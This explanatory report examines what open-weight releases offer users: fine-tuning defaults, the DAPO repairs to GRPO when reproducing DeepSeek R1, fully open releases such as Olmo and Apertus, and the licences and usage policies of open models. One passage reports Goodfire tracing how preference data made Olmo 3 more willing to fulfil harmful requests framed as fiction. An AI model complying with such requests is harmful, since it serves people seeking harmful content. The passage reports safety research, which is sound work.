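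The best evidence that most users lose little by not knowing the original training comes from O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. They planned 1,008 training runs on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using four customers' datasets. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average.

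The same rate worked for a 30B mixture-of-experts model that O'Neill and colleagues had left out when they derived the rule. LoRA also achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A user with only a model's weights and architecture can therefore do nearly as well as one who tunes every setting, at least on tasks like these.

The tasks were favourable, though, because each dataset had 5,000 examples that the company had already refined until they passed the customer's own test. LoRA did much worse when Qu and colleagues used it to teach Llama 2-7B programming from 100,000 examples. The model scored 27.8% on HumanEval with LoRA and Adam, compared with 35.6% after full fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues used a rank of 8, while O'Neill and colleagues used 64, which may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that for every result they got with LoRA, some full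 fine-tuning run had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Finding that run took a search over learning rates, so LoRA is still attractive to people who can't run such a search.

Full fine-tuning also has reasonable public defaults for the learning rate, but they are less precise. O'Neill and colleagues found the best rate near 0.00003, and Zhao and colleagues chose rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for the six published models. Bethune and colleagues used a thirtieth of the highest pretraining rate. The weights don't contain that pretraining rate, but for their own models the rule gives 0.00001 to 0.00003, which is within the range that other people would search without knowing it.

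A default setting is only safe with the method it was made for. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Tripling the LoRA rate to 0.003 left Llama-3.1-8B no better than before fine-tuning in all 16 runs. Community libraries such as Axolotl reduce the risk of such mistakes by providing ready-made settings files for many popular models. New or unusual models may not have these files until somebody has tried fine-tuning them.

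### An illustrative budget

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune all the weights of an 8B model, and one full run takes 40 GPU-hours at $3 each. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The company doesn't know which optimizer or learning rate to use, so it considers two optimizers and five rates. A short trial is a tenth as long as a full run.

| Approach | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
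| Ten full runs, one for each combination | 400 | $1,200 |
| Ten short trials, then one full run | 80 | $240 |
| Developer's published recipe with three short trials, then one full run | 52 | $156 |
| Developer's published recipe, one full run | 40 | $120 |

The recipe saves a sensible company at most $120, because without it the company would use short trials. Compared with the full search, the recipe saves up to $1,080. The $120 saving falls to $84 if the company checks a few rates around the published one. This check is worthwhile because the best rate also depends on the user's data. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for full fine-tuning varied by about a factor of two between datasets.

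Short trials can mislead. Some of O'Neill and colleagues' runs with a constant high rate looked competitive partway through but ended far worse than the alternative. If one time in ten a trial leads the company to a setting that makes the model worth $2,000 less, the recipe is worth another $200 on average for avoiding that loss, which is more than it saves in GPU time.

A full run on a model with a trillion weights might cost 100 times as much, or $12,000. Ten short trials would cost another $12,000, so some users would skip them and guess.

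### Who loses time and who gets a worse model

If the developer doesn't disclose the learning rate or optimizer, users can find good ones by trying several, which mostly just takes time. But they can't recreate the developer's own data or a checkpoint from before the learning rate decay, however many training runs they do.

| User | What would help most | Cost of not having it |
|---|---|---|
| A company teaching a popular model a narrow task with LoRA | A tested learning rate | Close to nothing, since public defaults work |
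| A team fine-tuning all the weights of a mid-sized model | The optimizer and learning rates | Hours or days of trial runs |
| A team that can afford only one run of a very large model | The same | Possibly a worse model, if it guesses badly |
| People with little data, such as speakers of a rare language | Original data for replay | A worse model if they don't use replay, and possibly a slightly worse one with public substitutes |
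| A company that needs the model to keep its general abilities | The optimizer and a sample of the original data | More forgetting, which public text can probably reduce |
| A lab building a general assistant from a base model | A checkpoint from before the decay | About one point on standard tests, judging by Yano and colleagues' 8B models |

Some users will also test a fine-tuned model only on its new task and not notice that it has become worse at other tasks. Trying more learning rates won't help if they choose among the results using the same narrow test. They can catch the problem without the developer's help by running a few general tests before and after fine-tuning.

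## Repeating or extending the developer's own training: what the recipe is worth

Fine-tuning adds something to a finished model. Some people instead want to repeat or extend the developer's own training. They may want to give another model the same abilities, continue the training from where the developer stopped, or rerun it with one change to see its effect.

| Aim | Starting point | What it takes besides the weights |
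|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for a new task | The finished model | The user's own examples |
| Give another model the same ability | Any suitable base model | The developer's method, settings and training material, or good substitutes |
| Continue the developer's training | A late checkpoint | The same, plus the learning rate at that point and preferably the optimizer's running averages |
| Repeat the training with one change | An early checkpoint or random numbers | The data and its order, the code and all the settings |

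A research paper usually names the main method and some of the settings. The training program contains many smaller decisions, and the paper may leave out one that matters. Outsiders ran into this problem in early 2025 when they tried to reproduce the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and named its training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), but did not publish the training code or data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

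For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

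Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, the program tries to increase

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" moves any ρ outside the range to the nearest end of it. Once a token in a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it still likelier brings no further gain. This keeps the model from changing too much in one round.

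An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the rewards, and that model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO compares answers within a group instead, which saves a lot of memory.

### From 30 points to 50

DeepSeek had also tried its method on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba that anyone can download. The trained model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) describes how a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match that score. Their first GRPO run, from the same base model, scored only 30%. They then added five repairs, one after another.

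| Version | AIME 2024 score | Problem the repair addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | Training punished sound reasoning for running out of space |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | The model stopped trying unusual approaches |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | The model had no gradual warning that an answer was too long |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | Each token in a long answer counted for too little |
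| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | Many questions had nothing left to teach |

Overlong filtering excludes from the training calculation any answer that reaches the length limit before it finishes. Training programs normally penalize these answers even if the reasoning was correct up to that point, which gives the model a misleading signal.

The team raised the upper limit on ρ from the usual 1.2 (ε = 0.2) to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8, a change called Clip-Higher. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one round. A token at 90% has no effective limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Likely phrases therefore become more likely while the probability of unusual ones barely changes, and soon the answers in a group are nearly identical.

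Soft overlong punishment leaves the reward unchanged for answers of up to 16,384 tokens. From there to the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point of reward.

The token-level loss gives every token the same weight. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Under plain GRPO, the model therefore learns little from good long reasoning, and training hardly discourages long stretches of gibberish. The token-level loss added only one point, but Yu and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

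Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the chance of 16 right answers is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Such questions become more common as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful. The repaired program discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full. It has to generate more answers, but the model reached the same score sooner.

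The finished system beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The team published its code, settings and 17,000 training questions, so others could start at 50 points instead of 30.

### What the comparison cannot isolate

The repairs produced the 20-point rise for one team with one set of questions. This doesn't show that DeepSeek used the same repairs and left them out of its paper. Yu and colleagues suggest only that the paper may have omitted critical details.

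The 17-point gap between the first run and DeepSeek's result could have several other causes. The ByteDance team collected its own questions and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can easily check. These questions may have differed in quality from DeepSeek's, and the two teams may also have used different learning rates, length limits and amounts of computing.

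The gain from each repair is also uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and the team averaged scores over 32 attempts at each. Chance variation in the answers could give each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.3 points, before counting differences between training runs. The gains from 36 to 38 and from 41 to 42 are both smaller than 2.3 points. Each gain also depends on which repairs came before it.

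*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a second ByteDance project, shows how much the order can matter. The team started from PPO, which scored 5 on the same test with the same base model, and raised the score to 60 with seven changes, including Clip-Higher and the token-level loss. They then removed each change in turn from the finished system. The score fell by 14 points without Clip-Higher and by 7 without the token-level loss, whereas adding these changes in the earlier project had gained only 2 points and 1 point. The losses from removing each of the seven changes individually add up to 123 points, more than twice the total improvement of 55. Each change was worth more when the others were present, so leaving one item out of a recipe may lose far more than that item's share of the improvement.

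### What DeepSeek has published since

The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives many of the settings that outsiders wanted. For R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, the paper lists the learning rate, the batch size, the rewards and the length of training (10,400 steps).

DeepSeek's paper gives ε, GRPO's clipping parameter, as 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. This lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to 11% in one round, compared with 1.28% after ByteDance's repair. DeepSeek explains that a low value makes training ignore many tokens and weakens the model, while a high one can make training unstable. The paper doesn't give the value for DeepSeek's Qwen experiment, but if it was similar, anyone who ran GRPO with the common value of 0.2 was using a very different algorithm from DeepSeek's.

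The length limits also differ. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer at first and up to 65,536 after step 8,200, when its scores jumped. Fewer answers would have reached such high limits, so DeepSeek may never have needed ByteDance's first repair.

These settings are a large part of the recipe, but rerunning the training also requires the training questions and code. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), an independent study of the model's reasoning, noted that the data for R1's reasoning stage "remains unknown".

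### What other replications found

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's models. Some researchers tried to repeat a different part of the work, distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. DeepSeek had used R1 to help write 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them, but it kept the examples private.

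Outsiders could replace this dataset because they had R1's weights. They collected questions, ran R1 on them, checked the answers and trained models on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The table compares models with 32 billion weights, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Training examples | Number | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's private dataset | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM, an open dataset | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
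| Light-R1, an open dataset | 76,000, plus 3,600 harder ones | 73.0 |
| LIMO, an open dataset | 817 | 57.1 |

Models trained on the open datasets AM and Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's result, so for this purpose, access to DeepSeek's private dataset would have saved little more than the time and computing needed to make a replacement. Test questions in the training data may have raised some of the scores, though. Of the datasets Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only Light-R1 and LIMO came with reports of proper checks for this.

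Reinforcement learning was harder to reproduce because outsiders could use R1's weights to generate good answers but could not recover the settings that produced the model. The ByteDance team still passed DeepSeek's score on the Qwen base about two months after R1's release. Outsiders needed those months and a great deal of computing to make up for the missing details, but DeepSeek gained no lasting lead from them on this test.

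### Recipes that work on other models

The formula for added value compares two people who both have the weights, so it leaves out the help a recipe can give to someone who has never downloaded them. The ByteDance repairs are useful to anyone who trains a reasoning model with GRPO, whatever base model they start from. If that base model comes from another developer, the repairs make that developer's own recipe less valuable.

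*VAPO* is some evidence that techniques transfer, since Clip-Higher and the token-level loss, at the same numerical settings, helped a different algorithm. But both projects came from ByteDance and used the same base model and mathematics test, so they can't show how well the techniques work elsewhere.

People can use another model's recipe as a list of things to try, but they have to test each item on their own model. A change that gains six points on one model may not gain six on another.

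Recipes for the earlier stages of training can also be reused. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's published Qwen3 architecture, but not its weights, to train a small model from scratch with a variant of the Muon optimizer and mostly public datasets.

### What fully open releases contain

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) defines full openness as open weights, data, code, recipes and values. Apertus, a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, released version 1.5 in October 2026. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, develops the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes every stage of training, every checkpoint and all the data. Ai2 released the newest Olmo model, Olmicro, on 30 November.

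| | Apertus 1.5 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 and 70 billion weights, for text, images and audio | Five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights |
| Checkpoints | One for each later stage of training, plus major intermediate ones | 1,707, from all three stages |
| Data | A list of every training dataset with its version and licence, plus the fine-tuning examples and preference data | The training data |
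| Code | 14 repositories for preparing data, training and testing | Training and test code |
| Other records | A charter of the values that guided the later stages | Training logs, test results and short experiments with the architecture |

The Apertus project made version 1.5 by continuing to train its version 1.0 models, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. It used about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, adding images and audio. Outsiders could attempt something similar because version 1.0 also came with checkpoints, training code and the programs that prepared its data.

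Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* suggests that users resume a training run or branch from a checkpoint to compare two methods. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest takes a week on 16 such machines. Ai2 trained all five models with the same recipe, and a trend line fitted to the four smaller ones predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. A researcher may therefore be able to test an idea on the small models before paying for a large run.

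Other groups publish similar material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-weight model trained on AMD chips, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes a fully open model with 535 billion weights that was still in training in October.

*Project Greenhouse* doesn't count a model as fully open if its developer published everything about the later training but started from someone else's open-weight model. The DAPO system is one example. Although anyone can repeat its reinforcement learning, nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the pretraining of the Qwen model it started from.

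Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight models in ability. A user who only wants the best answers may do better with a stronger model that comes without a recipe.

### Research that weights alone do not allow

Answering questions about how a model came to behave as it does requires the actual data and checkpoints from its training, not substitutes of equal quality.

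Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2026) wanted to know which kinds of text had taught Olmo 3 to reason about people's feelings and intentions. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, they estimated how strongly individual training documents had influenced the model's answers to four sets of test questions. The complete collection has about 1.26 billion documents, so they used a sample of 5.68 million and combined the results into 576 categories. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, answers to the social reasoning questions relied unusually heavily on literature, discussion threads and other writing about people, while answers to the other three sets relied more on explanatory text.

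The team then used unlearning to make the model forget the most influential documents about literature. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it forgot random documents from the same category. Matlin and colleagues call this partial evidence of cause and effect. Someone with only the weights could have measured the model's social reasoning but could not have known which documents to examine.

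Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, traced a safety problem in a similar way. One stage of Olmo 3's training used pairs of answers, with one marked as better, and it improved the model overall but made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests presented as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the better answer complied with a harmful request and the worse one discouraged the user. The researchers could then alter the data, train again and compare the result with the official checkpoint. They also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, the model became more willing to write stories about flatulent characters killing fish in a pond.

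Ai2 has an interest in promoting these examples, but they depend on more than the weights. Other studies mainly need checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compared a model's internal activity with human brain activity as the model learned language. Its main experiments used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, taken between one billion and about four trillion training tokens. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model of its size with enough checkpoints.

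### The cost of training again

A complete recipe is of little direct use to people who can't afford to run it. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory estimated the computing cost of reproducing several small models and compared it with their own.

| Model | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Over $1.5 million |
| SmolLM3-3B | $719,000 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | $200,000 |
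| Puro-2B, best version | $6,900 |
| Puro-2B, shorter version | $4,400 |

The models differ in size and ability, so the table isn't a ranking of efficiency. The best Puro-2B comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024. The Puro figures assume a price of about 31 cents per GPU-hour and count only active training time. A lab that rents at a higher price or makes mistakes will pay more.

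At this price, a university can afford to change one thing and train again. Luo and colleagues trained two versions from the same checkpoint with the same pool of data. For one, they put the data in random order. For the other, they placed the better material later and averaged the weights of six late checkpoints. Based on a trend fitted to the random-order runs, reaching the second version's quality with random ordering would have cost about $16,500 instead of $6,900, or 2.4 times as much. By that estimate, this part of the recipe saved roughly $9,600 on a single small run. The difference remained after the team fine-tuned both versions in the same way.

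Someone with only the finished weights could not have made this comparison, because they would have had no checkpoint from before the two runs diverged and no record of the data or its order.

### Why developers withhold recipes

Privacy was one of Meta's reasons for caution about releasing training data, and DeepSeek's paper contains an example of the problem. Some of the prompts used to train DeepSeek's reward models came from users who had agreed to share their data to improve the model, which isn't the same as agreeing to have it published.

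Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold code and settings, which contain no personal information. Companies more likely withhold them because of competition. Recipes transfer between models, so a company that publishes one helps its rivals improve even unrelated models. This also makes publication more useful to everyone else, so the company's interest and the public's can diverge most over the best recipes.

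Publishing data can also invite copyright disputes, and avoiding them takes work. The Apertus project excluded material with restrictive licences and removed pages from older web collections if the pages' owners had since opted out. A developer that did neither is more exposed to disputes if it publishes its sources.

### How much AI agents reduce the cost of rediscovery

Coding agents can also start training experiments, read the results and propose the next change. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), agents started from plain GRPO, invented variants and tested them on mathematics questions. The paper describes both improvements and failures, and the failed ideas also used computing time.

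Agents save a lab more on staff than on computing. As an invented example, suppose a lab without the recipe needs 30 trial runs at $5,000 each to find a missing detail.

| Approach | Staff or agents | Training runs | Total | Added value of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's recipe, one run | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | |
| Engineers search for the detail | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 |
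| Agents search, with as many trials | $10,000 | $150,000 | $160,000 | $150,000 |
| Agents search, with half the trials | $10,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 | $75,000 |

Agents that only replace the engineers cut the recipe's value by about half. Reducing it further would require better guesses or cheaper trials. Small models like Olmicro may make pretraining trials cheaper, since pretraining results seem to follow a predictable trend. Reinforcement learning may be less predictable. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow during training and lead to very different results.

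The real saving would be hard to measure. A fair test would give agents only what outsiders knew in January 2025 and record the cost of reaching 47 points, but agents built in 2026 have probably already read about Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling. Because such fixes are published, agents can often look one up instead of rediscovering it, so each published recipe makes the next withheld one easier to replace.

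Agents can't recover a developer's original data in this way. They might find a recipe that produces a model as good as Olmo 3, but Goodfire could not have used that recipe to find which training examples weakened Olmo 3's refusals.

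## Usage policies and licences: whom they bind and what they change

Someone who can run a model's weights may still lack permission to use them, or may have permission only for some purposes. The licence and the acceptable-use policy (AUP) set these limits, which can affect whether a company adopts a model and what it builds with it.

### Where developers put their rules

A model card may warn against certain uses, but Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that a card is not an enforceable contract. Developers try to make an acceptable use policy binding by including it in a licence or in terms of service. Chae and colleagues compared this practice across five model families.

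| Model family | Where the rules are | Stated response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | An AUP that is part of Meta's custom licence | Ending the licence |
| Stable Diffusion | Clauses in the licence itself | Restricting use |
| DeepSeek | An attachment to the company's own licence | Restricting use |
| Gemma | A separate policy that belongs to Google's terms of use and that the model card cites | Restricting use |
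| Qwen | A separate policy that the model card and licence don't mention | Warnings, removal and other steps |

Stable Diffusion's licence is a responsible AI licence (RAIL), a type that grants broad permission but lists forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5%. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) grouped 77 clauses from seven licences with use restrictions into 22 kinds, so the licences overlap a good deal.

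Qwen models usually come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. They made up 19.2% of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues surveyed. Many people therefore use a model whose developer has a usage policy they may never have seen.

The policies also differ in length. Klyman found 127 kinds of forbidden use in the AUPs of 30 developers. Among those that released weights, Meta and Stability AI each banned 44, while the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, banned six. All 30 policies banned illegal content, but only seven mentioned weapons. Klyman suggests that a long list may put little burden on open developers because they often can't enforce it against individual users.

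A company's usage policy doesn't necessarily cover its downloadable models. Mistral's terms banned 38 kinds of use, but the company released Mixtral under Apache 2.0 without an acceptable use policy.

### What a company's lawyer checks

Lawyers at software companies routinely examine licences before engineers may use outside code. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences of the RAIL kind, acknowledged that use restrictions would need the same scrutiny. For a model, the lawyer has to answer questions like these:

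- Is commercial use allowed? Meta released its music model MusicGen-Large under a non-commercial licence.
- Is the company too big? Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL restricted firms with more than 100 million users.
- Is the planned product forbidden? An early Stable Diffusion licence banned medical advice and the interpretation of medical results.
- Can the company train other models on the outputs? Meta's Llama 2 licence banned using them to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence lifted the ban but required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama".
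- Who pays if a third party sues? Meta's Llama licences require users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model.

Apache 2.0 permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, and it includes an express patent licence. Users have to keep the copyright notices, and the developer gives no warranty. The MIT licence is similar but has no express patent licence. A lawyer who has approved either licence before can quickly approve another model released under it.

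Model weights released without a licence are harder for a company to approve, because US law hasn't settled whether copyright protects them. If it does, copying them without permission is infringement. A permissive licence grants that permission, so copying is safe whether or not copyright protects the weights, at least as far as the developer's own rights are concerned.

The earlier invented example can illustrate the value of this certainty. The firm expects $10,000 of benefit from a model. If its lawyer sees a 5% chance of a dispute that would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so a clear licence is worth $5,000 to the firm. If the chance is 10% or more, the firm does without the model unless the licence is clear, so a clear licence is worth the full $10,000. It is worth much less if the firm can easily switch to a similar model that has a clear licence.

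No licence from the developer removes every legal risk. Chae and colleagues note that people with rights over the training data may still make claims, and an open-source licence for the weights doesn't cover those rights.

An acceptable use policy (AUP) can make a model less valuable to a company that follows it. A clinic that honours a ban on medical advice can't use the model for its main work, and even a company with a permitted purpose has to pay someone to check that it is permitted. Klyman suggests that one reason some developers publish no AUP is that a customer's cautious legal team may recommend a competing model without restrictions.

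### Why the policies are hard to enforce

The argument that AUPs on open weights are weakly enforceable rests on four claims:

- Copyright may not protect weights, so the developer may have nothing to license.
- A policy that is only linked from a page may not form a contract.
- Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 leave no room for limits on use.
- The developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

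A software developer can normally withdraw permission from anyone who breaks a licence's conditions, and further copying then infringes copyright. This remedy only works if copyright protects the material, and Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

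Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because compiled software is a translation of code that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but a court could reject it, and Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in 2026. A developer could also argue that its weights contain copyrighted text from the training data, but this would be awkward for companies defending themselves against authors who make the same claim.

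Copyright probably protects the developer's inference code, but this gives the developer little control, because users can run the weights with other code, as they did with Mixtral.

A contract can restrict how people use something that copyright doesn't protect, but only if they agreed to the contract. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to when the user had no real notice of them. Qwen's policy is especially weak on this point because the model card doesn't mention it. Henderson and Lemley think a company can easily make its terms binding if it tries. Most US courts enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice, and Meta and Stability AI require people to click to accept their agreements before an official download.

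Clicking to accept a model's terms binds only the person who agreed. People often upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has made no contract with the original developer.

Federal copyright law can also override contract terms that create rights equivalent to copyright. US courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying transcriptions, because Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics.

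Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most likely to fail under this doctrine, because they restrict copying and competition. A ban on impersonating people is more likely to survive a challenge because it protects privacy and reputation. The clauses that matter most for safety may therefore be easier to defend in court than those that protect the developer's business.

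**Conflict with the licence.** Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use and change the work, and lists the conditions for redistributing it. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate acceptable use policy (AUP) conflicts with those rights and that the licence will often prevail. This problem affects Qwen but not Llama or the RAIL family, whose licences contain the use restrictions.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for models, with an acceptable use policy attached. The revised licence would no longer count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition prohibits restrictions on fields of use. A developer that adds use restrictions may also have to give documentation to downstream developers, a duty from which the EU AI Act exempts most models under free and open-source licences.

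A company that runs its own model can monitor accounts to detect misuse and close those responsible. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had used its model to imitate a US presidential candidate. Developers of open weights usually have no record of how their models are used, because people run them on their own machines.

Some misuse is public, though. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone could have found those websites, so secrecy can't explain why the models' developers hadn't sued first.

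As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although they thought such lawsuits were probably coming. Meta came closest in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

They suggest that self-interest may explain part of this reluctance. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it. If a company persuades a court to enforce online terms strictly, it could later lose a case over its own data collection. If it fails to persuade the court, the ruling would set a precedent against its own policy.

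The four claims don't all apply to every user. A business that clicked to accept the Llama licence and then openly broke a specific safety rule would have good reason to worry about a lawsuit, while an anonymous person who got a copy from another site would have very little.

Legislation could fill some of the gap. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a term will be enforceable for open weights. They prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, which would apply even to people who never agreed to a licence.

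### The Apertus download gate

The Apertus project tries to bind users to its acceptable-use policy while keeping a standard licence. Xu and colleagues say the Apertus 1.5 weights are available under Apache 2.0 "behind a gated download that records assent to the acceptable-use policy". The gate covers the finished models and the checkpoints from each later stage of training. It also lets the project contact deployers about updates.

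A gate that requires users to accept the policy before they can download the weights is a better basis for a contract than a link in a model card. The project can show that a particular account accepted the policy, and the user can't easily claim not to have known about it. The gate does less to address the other problems.

| Problem | What the gate changes |
|---|---|
| Copyright may not protect the weights | The project has a separate agreement to rely on, though a US court might still find that copyright law overrides it |
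| The user may not have agreed | The project has a record of assent from everyone who uses the official download |
| Apache 2.0 permits any use | The conflict remains, and a user could argue that the licence prevails |
| Copies spread | Apache 2.0 allows redistribution, and people who get a copy elsewhere don't pass through the gate |
| The project can't see how people use the model | It knows who downloaded the model but not what they do with it |

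Most of the cases above are American, and a Swiss or EU court might treat the agreement differently.

The contact list may be more useful than the record that users agreed to the terms. When Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's chat template, many people who had already downloaded the model had no reason to look for a new file. A developer with a list of deployers can tell them about such a fault, or about a newly discovered safety problem. Collecting contact details slightly delays every user and takes away some of their privacy.

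### How terms get lost

Many open models descend from other open models, so restrictions can be lost each time someone fine-tunes a model and uploads the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied how licences changed within these families on Hugging Face. It found 162 types of licence and a consistent drift away from Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL terms. Descendants of models under those terms often had more permissive licences, or "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

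That explanation fits the data, but the data do not record why people chose the licences they did. Someone who fine-tunes a model may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the original model's licence.

Terms also disappear when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by giving the application a permissive licence. Some programmers may have meant that licence to cover only their own code, but a company that reads only the application's licence wouldn't learn about the model's restrictions.

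Putting a new licence on a model doesn't remove any rights the original developer may have. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned Llama under the MIT licence can't grant permissions that Meta withheld. A careful lawyer therefore has to trace a model back to its base model and read every licence along the way. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. A model card that names the base model and its licence can save hours of this work.

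Jewitt and colleagues built prototype software that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Many of these conflicts may therefore come from carelessness, which better tools and labels could reduce. Such tools would not stop people from removing the terms on purpose.

Most people who use a mislabelled model that has lost a clause of its original policy probably never do anything the clause forbade. To learn whether acceptable use policies (AUPs) reduce misuse, researchers would have to compare similar models with and without them. Chae and colleagues call for such studies but warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish.

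### What a policy can still do

An acceptable use policy mainly influences people who intend to comply. Klyman expects companies to follow the policies because breaking them carries legal risk, even if the developer seldom enforces them. Henderson and Lemley agree that a company may obey a legally doubtful term to avoid a long lawsuit. They also cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts a court wouldn't enforce.

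A specific policy can change what these users decide. A product manager who reads that the developer forbids unsupervised medical advice may add a human reviewer or choose another model. A general ban on breaking the law adds almost nothing, because the law already applies.

Usage policies can discourage useful work. The Llama 3.2 terms banned intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith researchers, who do this to find weaknesses. The ban could deter a university researcher who would have reported a fault, while someone planning a crime may ignore it. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, which found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. A developer could fix this with a short clause that permits responsible testing.

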